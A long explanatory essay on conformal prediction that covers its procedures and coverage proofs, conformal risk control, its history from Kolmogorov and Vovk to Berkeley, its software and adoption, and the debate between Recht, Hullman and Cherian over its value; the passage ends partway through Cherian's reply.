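# Conformal prediction: how a statistical guarantee reached applied machine learning, and whether AI alignment could follow

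## How conformal prediction adds a guarantee to a trained model

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for quantifying the uncertainty in a predictive model's output. It returns a set of possible answers, called a prediction set, rather than the single answer an ordinary model gives. The set is a few labels in a classification task, or an interval of values when the task is to predict a number. The user chooses how often the set may miss the true answer, and a short theorem bounds the rate of misses at that level. The theorem assumes nothing about how the model works and very little about the data. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing the method in the late 1990s, but it was widely adopted in machine learning only about two decades later. The history of its adoption also matters outside statistics, including to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make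 AI systems act as people intend, who would like guarantees of their own that engineers will use.

A neural network that names the object in a photograph usually ends with a softmax, a formula that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers, one per label, that add up to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but training does not ensure that an image scored 0.92 for "fox squirrel" has a 92% chance of showing one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that softmax outputs may be arbitrarily overfit, so labels scored 0.99 can be wrong far more than 1% of the time. A user who adds labels to a list until their scores sum to 0.9 has no assurance that the list will contain the right label 90% of the time.

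Conformal prediction keeps the model's untrustworthy numbers and measures how they relate to the correct answers on a calibration set. This is a set of cases with known answers, which the model must not have seen in training. The procedure is a wrapper, meaning that it uses a finished model's outputs without changing the model.

### The split procedure

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, so called because the user splits the labelled data into one part that trains the model and another that calibrates it. The user has two things to choose. One is the target error rate, written α, which is the share of misses he or she is willing to accept. The other is a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. For the image classifier a natural score is one minus the softmax output of the label in question. For a model that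 predicts a number, it is the distance between the prediction and the candidate value. The rest is mechanical:

1. Hold out n labelled cases from training.
2. Compute the score of the true answer in each of these n cases.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new input, score every possible answer and return all those that score no higher than the threshold.

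Suppose the threshold for the classifier is 0.85. Then the prediction set for a new photograph contains every label with a softmax output of at least 0.15, which may be one label for a clear picture and four for a blurred one. If the network is overconfident, it will have given the true label a very low output in many calibration cases. Those cases have high scores, which raise the threshold and enlarge the sets enough to compensate for the overconfidence.

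The user sets a target for coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. With α = 0.1, the target is at least 90%.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes only exchangeability. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) defines N variables as exchangeable if, for any collection of N values, all N! orders in which they might have arrived are equally likely. Cases drawn independently from one fixed population satisfy this. So do some dependent ones, such as balls drawn from an urn without replacement, which makes exchangeability a slightly weaker assumption than independence. The assumption fails if, say, all the calibration cases come from one hospital and the new case comes from another with different patients.

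Now take the n calibration scores together with the score that the true answer to the new case would have. Nobody knows this last score yet, but it exists, and the prediction set contains the truth exactly when it is no higher than the threshold. Suppose that no two of the n+1 scores are equal. By exchangeability the new score is equally likely to be the smallest of them, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It falls at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n+1, and the probability of that is k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, k/(n+1) is at least 1−α, and the rounding can add no more than 1/(n+1). So

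1−α ≤ coverage ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1).

Ties between scores can break the upper bound on coverage but not the lower one, because a tie can only help the new case get under the threshold. If every calibration case and every candidate answer had the same score, the procedure would always return every answer, and coverage would be 100% whatever α the user had chosen. Angelopoulos and Bates note that adding a vanishing amount of random noise to the scores breaks the ties and restores the upper bound, and that people usually skip this step in practice.

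This argument does not depend on the accuracy of the model or the shape of the distribution the data came from, which is why statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free. The guarantee also holds for any n, while many textbook results hold only as n grows without limit.

The argument depends on calibrating with cases the model was not trained on. Tibshirani (2022), in *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, discusses the shortcut most people would try first, which is to train the model on all the data and take the threshold from its errors on those same data. The model has been fitted to its training cases but not to the new one, so the new error is not exchangeable with the others. It will tend to be larger, so the intervals generally contain the true value less often than they should. Splitting the data restores exchangeability because the model is trained on neither the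 calibration cases nor the new case.

Suppose, for example, that a model estimates the weight of parcels from photographs, and a clerk weighs 19 parcels that were not used in training. The clerk sorts the 19 errors, ignoring their sign; the largest is 205 grams and the second largest is 118. With α = 0.1, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest error, 118 grams. If the model estimates that the next parcel weighs 900 grams, the prediction set is the interval from 782 to 1,018 grams. The 19 errors divide the possible values into 20 ranges, counting those at either end, and the next error is equally likely to fall in each. Eighteen of these ranges lie below the threshold, so coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

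The formula uses n+1 because the new case counts as one of the group. With 20 parcels instead of 19, a clerk who left out the new case would use the 18th smallest error, since 90% of 20 is 18, and coverage would be 18/21, a little under 86%. The formula gives the 19th smallest, and coverage of 19/21, a little over 90%. A useful set with 90% coverage needs at least nine calibration cases, and one with 99% coverage needs at least 99. With eight parcels and α = 0.1, the formula gives a rank of nine, but there are only eight errors, so the only set that keeps the guarantee is the set of all possible weights.

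### What a bad model costs

A worthless model gets the same guarantee as an excellent one, but its sets are larger. If the scores are pure noise, Angelopoulos and Bates explain, the set for a new photograph is a random sample of the labels, large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time but useless. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) add in their textbook draft, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, that a poorly fitting model's sets may even be infinite.

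Tibshirani reports experiments, from earlier work with Lei and others, that show how a model's quality affects its conformal intervals. The team simulated data with 200 cases and 2,000 features in three settings, one easy and two with complications such as heavy-tailed errors. They fitted five kinds of model in each setting, from the lasso (a form of linear regression that drops most features) to random forests, and varied how closely each model fitted its training data. Coverage stayed almost exactly at the intended 90% throughout, but the intervals were longer when the model had a larger error on new data. A poor model's intervals are longer because they include more values that hardly ever occur, which has no effect on coverage.

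The width of the intervals depends on the score as well as the model. If the score is the plain distance between the prediction and the true value, every interval has the same width, so cases that are easy to predict get wider intervals than they need. One remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of how large errors tend to be for similar inputs. In an example from the same work, this barely changed coverage (0.899 against 0.897) and cut the average interval length from 1.247 to 1.105, about 11%. Another remedy, conformalized quantile regression, starts from a model trained to predict a low and a high quantile of the answer, for instance the values that the truth should fall below 5% and 95% of the time. The score measures how far the true value lies outside or inside that range, and the calibration step then widens or narrows every range by the same amount. The guarantee still holds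 with either remedy, because its proof works for any score that the user fixes without looking at the calibration cases.

### How much one calibration set can be off

The theorem guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all the new cases that might arrive and all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. Averaging over new cases hides differences between kinds of case, which is a separate problem. Averaging over calibration sets matters because a user draws only one set, computes one threshold from it and may use that threshold for years. The coverage of that threshold can differ from the average, and how it varies between calibration sets can be calculated exactly.

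Imagine replacing each score by its percentile in the whole population of scores. Percentiles of randomly drawn cases are uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage of a threshold is simply its own percentile, and since the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, its coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. That quantity follows a well-known distribution, Beta(k, n+1−k), provided that the cases are independent draws and the scores have no ties. Its mean is k/(n+1), in agreement with the proof above, and its spread depends on n. At α = 0.1:

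| Calibration cases (n) | Rank used (k) | Mean coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points |

With 19 parcels, about one calibration set in twelve yields a threshold whose true coverage is below 80%, and the clerk cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that many cases for most purposes.

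Cherian, in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, concludes from the same Beta distribution that the exact finite-sample guarantee matters most when the calibration set is small and α is close to zero, and that elsewhere the useful parts of the method are the split and a good score. (The post misprints one of the distribution's parameters but gives the correct mean.) The rounding-up and the n+1, which make the theorem exact, shift coverage by an amount of order 1/n, while random variation in the calibration set shifts it by an amount of order 1/√n. With 100 cases and α = 0.1, the correction raises average coverage from 89.1% to 90.1%, while the standard deviation of coverage is three points. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, and it means that anyone who quotes the 90% should also quote n.

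Shafer and Vovk caution that the 95% in a 95% prediction set is the probability, before anyone has seen the data, that the procedure will produce a set containing the true label. They trace this point to Jerzy Neyman's work on confidence intervals in the 1930s. If there are only two possible labels, the procedure will sometimes return both, which is certain to be right, and sometimes neither, which is certain to be wrong. A user who sees an empty set therefore has no reason to give it a 95% chance of being right, even though the procedure may still be right 95% of the time.

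### Full conformal prediction

Setting aside cases for calibration leaves fewer for training the model, which is a problem when labelled data are scarce. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, avoids this split but requires a large amount of computation.

Full conformal prediction treats the new case like the training cases by adding it to the training data. Its label is unknown, so the procedure tries every candidate. For each candidate y, it trains the model on all n labelled cases plus the new input labelled y, computes the scores of all n+1 cases, and keeps y if the new case's score is no higher than the k-th smallest of the others. When y is the true label, the new case is exchangeable with the other n, so the earlier argument from ranks still applies. This requires a training method whose result does not depend on the order of the cases. Equivalently, the procedure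 tests each hypothesis "the label is y" and returns every label it fails to reject.

A classifier with 1,000 labels would need 1,000 rounds of training to produce a prediction set for one photograph. Some simple models allow shortcuts, but for a large neural network this takes too much computation to be practical. Shafer and Vovk had another setting in mind, in which labels arrive one at a time and each prediction uses everything seen so far. They show that errors in this setting are independent of one another, so in the long run 95% of the predictions are correct, even though they all use the same growing dataset.

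One compromise between the two versions is the jackknife+, which trains n models, each without one of the n cases, and uses the errors on the omitted cases. It avoids both splitting the data and retraining for each candidate, but Tibshirani gives its guaranteed coverage as only 1−2α, so a user who asks for 90% is guaranteed only 80%.

### From misses to other losses

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to tasks where the rate of misses is the wrong thing to bound. It bounds the average of a loss that the user chooses instead. For a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut, the loss can be the fraction of the polyp that the outline leaves out, which matters more to a doctor than whether the program classifies every one of thousands of pixels correctly.

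The program needs a dial, written λ, that makes its output more cautious as it goes up. For polyps, the outline at setting λ takes in every pixel to which the model gives a probability of at least 1−λ, so a higher λ means a larger outline. The loss is the fraction of the true polyp left outside. Let B be the largest value the loss can take, here 1. The user runs through the settings and picks the lowest λ for which

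n/(n+1) × (average calibration loss at λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the average loss over n+1 cases, assuming the new case has the largest possible loss. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the average calibration loss must be at most 0.0991 instead of 0.1. If the cases are exchangeable and the most cautious setting keeps every loss at or below α, the expected loss on the new case is at most α.

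Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on polyp images pooled from five public collections. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for checking. With α set at 0.1, the share of polyp pixels missed averaged 0.0987, just under the limit of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.0114 across splits.

Split conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. For the 19 parcels, the condition becomes (number of misses + 1)/20 ≤ 0.1, which allows at most one miss. The smallest threshold that misses only one parcel is the 18th smallest error.

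The formula requires that the loss never rise as the output becomes more cautious. To see why, suppose the user knew the loss on the new case at every setting and chose the least cautious setting at which the average of all n+1 losses is at most α. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the new case at that setting would be at most α. The real procedure assumes the largest possible loss on the new case, so it picks a setting at least as cautious. If more caution never raises the loss, the expected loss at the real setting is also at most α, but otherwise this doesn't follow.

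*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that if the loss falls as the settings become more cautious, one can start at the aggressive end, move towards caution and stop at the first setting that passes. If the loss goes up and down, the first setting to pass may do so only because of a chance dip in the calibration average. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, whatever α the user asked for, there are losses of this kind for which the formula gives an expected loss as close to B as one likes.

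A system that answers only when its confidence exceeds a cutoff can have such a loss if the loss is the error rate among the answers it gives. A higher cutoff usually lowers that rate, but not if some of the worst mistakes are among the most confident answers. One repair is to replace each case's loss at λ with the worst loss at λ or any more cautious setting. The new loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, so the guarantee holds again. But if the original loss swings widely, the new one may stay so high that only extremely cautious settings meet the target. A second repair applies the same operation to the average loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that this always gives a lower curve. For this second repair, Angelopoulos and colleagues could prove control only in the limit of many calibration cases.

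*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two steps. First, a falling loss makes the choice of setting stable, meaning that the setting chosen from n cases does about as well on the new case as one chosen with that case included. Second, stability gives control of the expected loss. Only the first step relies on the loss falling, so a user who can establish stability another way doesn't need a falling loss.

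## From a research group in London to standard software

Part of the mathematics behind the split procedure is half a century older than conformal prediction. In the 1940s the statisticians Samuel Wilks, Abraham Wald and John Tukey worked on tolerance intervals, which let a manufacturer measure a sample of items and state limits that will contain a chosen share of later ones. Angelopoulos and Bates note that statisticians of that time already knew that coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution. The older work had no way to put such limits on the predictions of any trained model. That method came from researchers in a different subject, the theory of random sequences.

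### From Moscow to Royal Holloway

Vladimir Vovk grew up in Chervonohrad, a mining town in western Ukraine, and first enrolled at a medical institute in Moscow, but he disliked anatomy. He retook the entrance exams, moved to the mathematics faculty of Moscow State University, and in 1980 became a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, who had given probability theory its modern axioms in the 1930s. They met about once a week for three years. Kolmogorov was then trying to define what makes a finite sequence of 0s and 1s random, whereas much of the earlier theory dealt with infinite sequences, which can't be observed in practice.

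Kolmogorov's answer uses the length of computer programs. Singling out one sequence of 1,000 binary digits from all those with exactly 500 1s takes about 995 bits, unless the sequence has a pattern. He called a sequence "Bernoulli" if no program much shorter than that can single it out. The sequence 010101… is not Bernoulli, because a very short program prints it. A sequence's randomness deficiency is, roughly, the gap between the 995 bits and the length of the shortest program that singles it out.

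Angelopoulos and Bates trace the nonconformity score to a local version of this idea. In a long row of 0s with a single 1 in it, the 1 is atypical because a short program can find it, while a program that finds one particular 0 has to contain that 0's position. A nonconformity score also ranks cases by how atypical they are, but it is more practical because a computer can calculate it. No program can calculate the length of the shortest program for every sequence.

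Kolmogorov's definition compares a sequence with its own rearrangements, so it captures exchangeability rather than independence. If a machine outputs exactly 500 ones and 500 zeros in random order, the digits are exchangeable but not independent, because the first 999 determine the last. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times gives exactly 500 heads only about one time in 40. In his first work on random sequences, Vovk changed Kolmogorov's definition to fit coin tossing better, and in 1986 he published a note, without proofs, on how exchangeability and independence are related for sequences of zeros and ones.

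Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, recalls meeting Alexander Gammerman, a computer scientist at Royal Holloway, University of London, in March 1995. Gammerman's first two hires were Vladimir Vapnik, who came part-time, and Vovk, who moved to Britain in June 1996. Vapnik was writing a book about support vector machines, a type of classifier he had helped invent, and the three men discussed them that summer. Vovk admits that he had never taken seriously the assumption that data are independent draws from one distribution. Vapnik relied on this assumption so completely that he often did not mention it, and Vovk at first found him hard to follow.

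Vovk applied his knowledge of typical sequences to Vapnik's problem. For each possible label, he asked whether the data would still look random if the new case were added with that label. Kolmogorov's theory provides an ideal test of randomness, and therefore an ideal predictor, but no computer can run either. Conformal prediction began as a computable approximation to this ideal.

### The first versions, 1998 to 2008

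The first version appeared in 1998 in "Learning by transduction", a conference paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, it used e-values, and a version with p-values followed in 1999, when Craig Saunders, a member of the same group, joined Gammerman and Vovk as an author. The change affects the size of the prediction sets. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis being tested is true, so in that case it reaches 10 or more at most 10% of the time. For the parcels in the earlier example, one simple e-value is the new parcel's error divided by the average of all 20 errors. To rule out a weight at α = 0.1, the clerk needs a ratio of at least 10, which requires the new error to be at least as large as the other 19 combined. The two largest of those 19 alone add up to 323 grams, so the prediction interval would extend at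 least 323 grams on either side of the estimate.

The p-value is the proportion of the 20 errors that are at least as large as the new one. It uses only the order of the errors and gives the interval of 118 grams on either side. Most later work has used p-values, though Vovk has since returned to e-values. One reason is that a method combining several splits of the data has a proof of coverage with e-values but not with p-values.

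In 2002, Vovk proved that errors are independent when labels arrive one at a time. That same year, Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split procedure, under the name "inductive confidence machines", in a paper on regression. Glenn Shafer, a statistician at Rutgers University, coined the current term "conformal predictor" on 1 December 2003, while he, Vovk and Gammerman were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, the first book on the subject. Springer published it in 2005.

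The group also tried to reach people who would use the method. Vovk and Gammerman presented it to the British Computer Society in London in June 2006. In the written version, *Hedging predictions in machine learning* (2007), Gammerman and Vovk complained that the powerful new algorithms of the day came without useful measures of confidence. Some of the tightest theoretical bounds on the probability of error were greater than 1 even for fairly clean data. They claimed that nearly any classification or regression algorithm could become a conformal predictor, and later tutorials repeated this selling point.

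Their main example used 9,298 handwritten digits, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. They gave the user the most plausible digit, rather than a prediction set, along with two figures: "confidence", which is 100% minus the p-value of the runner-up, and "credibility", which is the p-value of the winner. One image of a 6 shows why they wanted both. The program read it as a 4 with 98.93% confidence but only 1.43% credibility, because none of the ten digits fitted the image well. Gammerman and Vovk advised trusting a prediction only if its confidence was close to 100% and its credibility was at least about 5%, so a user following their advice would have rejected this one. At a target of 95%, the prediction set for the same image would be empty.

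In February 2007 Shafer lectured on the method at a workshop in San Diego. He and Vovk turned the lecture into the 2008 tutorial, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, one of the field's main journals. In 2009 Vovk and colleagues published an article for statisticians in the *Annals of Statistics*. So ten years after the first paper, anyone in machine learning or statistics could have read a full account of the method in a prominent journal. Few took it up, for reasons still in dispute.

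### A conference of its own, and the chemists

In September 2012 Papadopoulos and colleagues held the first Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction and its Applications (COPA) in Halkidiki, Greece. It has met every year since, and up to 2025 every meeting took place in Europe except for two years online during the pandemic. The organisers chose Gothenburg for the fifteenth, in September 2026. A specialist conference gives a small field somewhere to publish, but most attendees already know about the method.

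A 2017 classification of the scientific literature by KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, gives a rough measure of the field's size. It sorted papers into small topics, and the topic that included conformal prediction had 131 papers. Ten of them listed "conformal prediction" as a keyword. These were 32% of all papers with that keyword, which implies a total of about 31. The same topic also included papers on loose particles in aerospace relays and on airport pavements, so conformal prediction apparently did not fill even a small topic by itself. The count leaves out papers that used other keywords and may miss conference papers, but it still suggests that the technique was not popular.

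Drug discovery researchers were among the first outside computer science to take an interest in conformal prediction. A company may have a large library of compounds, very few of which act on the target, and every laboratory test costs money. Suppose 100 of 10,000 compounds are active. A classifier that labels everything "inactive" is right 99% of the time but finds none of the active compounds. For the same reason, prediction sets with 90% coverage over all compounds could miss every active one. Conformal prediction can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each class, a variant called Mondrian. The chemist calibrates the label "active" on known active compounds alone, using at least nine of them for α = 0.1, and discards every new compound whose prediction set doesn't include that label. On average, this loses no more than ten of the 100 active compounds.

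The savings depend on the model. If the model is good enough to discard 9,000 of the 9,900 inactive compounds, the laboratory tests 990 and finds 90 active ones, about one in 11 instead of one in 100. If its scores are pure noise, the procedure discards about a tenth of each class, and one test in 100 finds an active compound, as before. The guarantee limits the loss of active compounds in both cases, and the company can check the savings on compounds it has already tested. Paolo Toccaceli, Ilia Nouretdinov and Gammerman, all at Royal Holloway, published a study of this kind of problem in 2017.

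### American statisticians and the 2021 tutorial

The method reached a much larger audience through American statisticians. In 2011 Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman of Carnegie Mellon University, with James Robins of Harvard, circulated a paper on conformal prediction regions. Articles in leading statistics journals followed in 2013 and 2014. In 2018 Lei, Wasserman, Ryan Tibshirani and two others published a general treatment of regression, which contains the simulations with 2,000 features described earlier. The coverage theorem leaves open how close a conformal set comes to the smallest set with 90% coverage that someone who knew the true distribution of the data could choose. Lei and Wasserman found conditions under which the difference disappears as the amount of data grows.

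Angelopoulos and Bates report that Vovk remembers Wasserman's involvement as a landmark for the field. They say they learned of the method from Lei and Wasserman's work. So did Rina Barber at Chicago, Emmanuel Candès at Stanford, and Tibshirani and Aaditya Ramdas at Carnegie Mellon. These four wrote a series of papers together, including one on the jackknife+ and one that adapts the method to certain differences between the calibration data and the new cases. Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Candès presented "Conformalized Quantile Regression", also from 2019, at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

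At Berkeley, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Stephen Bates worked with Jitendra Malik and Michael Jordan to apply the method to image classifiers. In July 2021, Angelopoulos and Bates released their *Gentle Introduction*, which differs from earlier expositions mainly in its order. Gammerman and Vovk's 2007 article covers the split procedure in its eighth section, in about a page. The journal version of the Berkeley tutorial, *Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2023), opens with the split procedure and leaves the full version, which was the original method, until page 48. It gives the whole split procedure in about half a dozen lines of Python and links each code sample to a notebook that runs it on real data.

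Jordan and Tibshirani were the journal's two editors and Wasserman sat on its board, so by 2023 conformal prediction had influential supporters. The International Conference on Machine Learning, another of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops on distribution-free methods in July 2021 and July 2022. In industry, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a way to train a model and its conformal step together. This produces smaller prediction sets, but the conformal wrapper is no longer independent of the model.

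### Software

The basic procedure takes only a few lines of code, so users hardly need a library for it. Libraries are more useful for the variants, where the bookkeeping is easier to get wrong. MAPIE, an open-source Python package, follows the conventions of scikit-learn, the standard toolkit for machine learning outside deep learning, so scikit-learn users can add prediction intervals to their existing models with familiar commands.

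A second package, crepes, draws more directly on the European community's work. Its documentation lists eight works, starting with the second edition of the 2005 book and the split paper of 2002. Vovk is an author of four. The other four are by Henrik Boström, Ulf Johansson and their colleagues, on subjects such as random forests and Mondrian thresholds, and two of these come from COPA's proceedings. The list includes nothing by the American statisticians. The European group's work therefore also reached software by its own route, which histories that start with the Berkeley tutorial tend to omit.

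### Papers and users

The number of papers has grown quickly since about 2021. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) covers a narrow use of the method, predicting how much a treatment would change one person's outcome. Every paper it found dates from 2021 to 2025, with more in the later years, although the total was small and preprints were the most common type. A 2026 survey by Ashby and colleagues covers 106 papers on conformal prediction for large language models, more than three times the number that KTH's figures imply for the whole subject in 2017. The two counts use different methods, so the ratio is rough, but the difference in method is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

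Papers are evidence of interest among researchers, and most of the applications they describe are demonstrations. In one, Angelopoulos and Bates used harmless comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to set the threshold of an existing toxic-comment detector so that it would flag at most 10% of harmless comments. The detector then caught 70% of the toxic ones. This result is useful, but it comes from a public benchmark and doesn't show whether any website uses the system. The same is true of the studies they cite on criminal-justice forecasts and robot planning. As of 2022, Angelopoulos and Bates knew of early clinical experiments in hospitals but described real deployments there as "still to come".

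The fullest recent list of actual users is in *Preface to 'Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction'* (Nguyen, Barber and colleagues, 2026). It names three organisations, with uneven evidence. The *Washington Post* used the method to estimate outstanding votes on election night in 2020, and the preface cites a first-hand account, a technical report by John Cherian and Lenny Bronner, who worked on the newspaper's model. The preface also reports a successful deployment at the drug company AstraZeneca that reduced the number of compounds needing laboratory tests, but doesn't say by how many. Its source is the 2017 paper from Royal Holloway, and Gammerman is an author of both the paper and the preface. The claim may well be true, but a university's research paper is weaker evidence of what a company does than the company's own account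 would be. Finally, the preface states that conformal prediction underpins the anomaly detection in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but cites no source.

One well-documented user and two plausible ones are few for a method with so many papers. The true number is surely higher, since companies rarely announce which statistical procedure sets their error bars, and anyone can copy the few lines of code into a private system without leaving a public trace. Still, the evidence for wide adoption is much stronger for research and software than for routine use in production.

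### Standing in 2026

The preface introduces a special issue of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, whose six editors come from both branches of the field. Nguyen, Gammerman and Vovk are at Royal Holloway, and Barber is one of the American statisticians. The other two are Johanna Ziegel of ETH Zurich and Vicky Copley of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence. Of the issue's ten articles, three are literature surveys, including the one on language-model papers, and four extend the theory, including Angelopoulos's work on losses that do not fall steadily. The other three apply the method to train delays, simulations of fluid flow and the quality of synthetic images.

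Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published a much longer second edition of their book in December 2022. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues collects the theory in the form that American statisticians gave it. It has been available as a free draft since November 2024. Cambridge University Press is to publish it, and Nguyen and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming in 2026.

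## Competing accounts of why it spread and what it is worth

In early 2024 Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote a series of blog posts questioning whether conformal prediction helps anyone who has to act on a prediction. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use information about uncertainty, and John Cherian, the statistician who had worked on the *Washington Post*'s election model, were among those who replied. Both took his criticism seriously but did not share his conclusion. Anyone who thinks the guarantee is nearly worthless also needs another explanation for why the method spread.

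### The advocates' case

Intervals based on a model's training errors are too narrow, a problem Candès (2020) calls "extreme for neural nets" in lecture slides. He then presents conformal prediction as evidence that predictive inference is "possible under no assumptions". The method makes no assumptions about the model or the shape of the data's distribution, but it still requires the data to be exchangeable.

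Barber argues in *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction* that checking a model's assumptions may require further assumptions. For instance, the usual prediction intervals from a linear regression are right only if the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere. An analyst can test for the bell shape, but the test may assume equal spread. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by relying on a single assumption about the order in which cases arrive. That assumption can also fail, but it is the same for every model.

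Advocates claim less in discussion than in their slogans. In a 2021 comment on Hullman's blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, Angelopoulos wrote in capital letters that the guarantee holds on average. He said a classifier could make all its errors on one class and still satisfy the theorem. He suggested treating the method as an "insurance policy" on top of a model that already estimates its own uncertainty reasonably well. If the model is badly wrong, the user can expect little beyond the average guarantee.

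Barber, Candès and colleagues wrote in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that average coverage is not enough for many practical applications, because people want to know that a prediction is valid for a given individual. The method's supporters had therefore stated its main weakness in print about five years before Recht's posts. They saw it as a problem to work on, and Angelopoulos told Hullman's readers that getting closer to guarantees for particular inputs was a main focus of the field.

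### Recht's objections

In *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, Hullman summarises and quotes Recht's posts. One of Recht's complaints is that conformal guarantees conflate the probability that the algorithm is correct with the probability that the prediction is correct. A reader of Hullman's post gave the example that people who see a single-label prediction set may assume the label is right at least 90% of the time, which the theorem doesn't imply. Suppose a classifier returns a single label for 600 of 1,000 images, and 510 of those labels are right. If 390 of the other 400 sets contain the true label, coverage is exactly 90%, but the single labels are right only 85% of the time. Users would prefer a guarantee for their particular input, but no distribution-free method can give a useful one in general.

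Recht also argues that acting on predictions tends to break the assumption behind them. For example, a hospital might calibrate a model that predicts which patients will get worse, using records from before anyone acted on its forecasts. Once doctors start moving patients with bad forecasts to intensive care, more of those patients recover, so the errors in the old records become a poor guide to the model's future errors.

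Recht also argues that coverage matters less when people can correct their mistakes. A doctor who can watch a patient and change the treatment next week may lose little by starting from the model's single best guess. With several chances to change course, he writes, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct". He thinks single predictions, followed by further action where needed, are enough for nearly optimal decisions.

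Finally, he accuses researchers of fixating on guarantees, which always concern coverage and never the width of the intervals. He points out that one can get 95% coverage with only two data points. With so few calibration cases, the split procedure has to return every possible value, so the user learns nothing from the result.

The claim about correcting mistakes needs conditions that the quoted sentence omits. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied under Hullman's post that he could accept the claim for a long run of small decisions, but not for one large decision with little room to adapt. His example was an election forecast that gives a candidate 49% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of three points. As a single prediction, the forecast is that the candidate will lose. But if the errors follow a bell curve, the candidate has about a 37% chance of winning, and a campaign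 that saw only the prediction might stop spending on a race it could win. Another reader noted that after a wrong diagnosis, the remaining treatments are usually worse than those available at the start.

Recht doesn't object to averages in general. His 2025 paper, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, offers a theoretical justification for the psychologist Paul Meehl's finding that statistical rules predict better than clinical experts. Recht argues that in the problems Meehl studied, people evaluate predictions and decisions only on average. The paper isn't about conformal prediction, but the distinction between average and individual performance may explain some of the disagreement over it. A hospital that classifies 10,000 scans a year at 90% coverage can use the fact that about 9,000 of the prediction sets will contain the right answer, but the 90% rate may not apply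 to a particular patient's scan.

### Hullman's reply: ask what the sets are for

Hullman grants all of these limitations. She compares them to the familiar complaint that a confidence interval's guarantee applies to the method that produced the interval rather than to the interval. Unlike Recht, she thinks nobody can judge conformal prediction in general, because its value depends on the decision, how the user builds the sets, and what the decision-maker would have had otherwise.

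Hullman's example is a doctor diagnosing a skin condition with help from a neural network. The network may be more accurate than the doctor on test images, but the hospital won't let it decide alone, partly because the doctor can examine and question the patient. If the network shows only its best guess, the doctor may fixate on it. If it always shows its top five, the length of the list carries no information. A conformal set is longer when the network is less sure, and it comes with some guarantee, even if not the one the doctor would choose. It might remind a hurried doctor of a condition they had overlooked, or distract them with conditions that don't apply. Hullman doesn't claim to know which effect is larger, and she asks whether people would still be better off with the sets once the patients no longer resemble the calibration cases.

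She also thinks Recht overlooks versions of the method that partly provide what he wants, such as those that set a separate threshold for each class. Designers also don't have to show every set, and could withhold those with one label if people read too much into them. In a follow-up post, *conformal prediction and people*, Hullman (2024) describes herself as more open-minded about the method than Recht. She writes that any number attached to uncertainty leaves something out, but that she often finds such a number more useful than a single estimate with no indication of error.

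A reader of another post on the same blog, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), proposed a modest interpretation of a set with two labels: the model can't classify this case at the accuracy the user asked for. That is information about the individual, though it doesn't give a probability for either label. This interpretation seems fair, because the size of the set depends on the patient's scan, while the 90% describes the procedure as a whole.

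### Cherian's reply: the credit belongs to the split and the score

Cherian, who has published on conformal prediction with Candès, asks what the method adds to what a sensible person might do anyway. He imagines a university admissions officer who wants a range for an applicant's final grades. A statistician who had never heard of conformal prediction could measure a model's errors on past students held out of training, find the size that 90% of those errors stay below, and add it to and subtract it from each new prediction.

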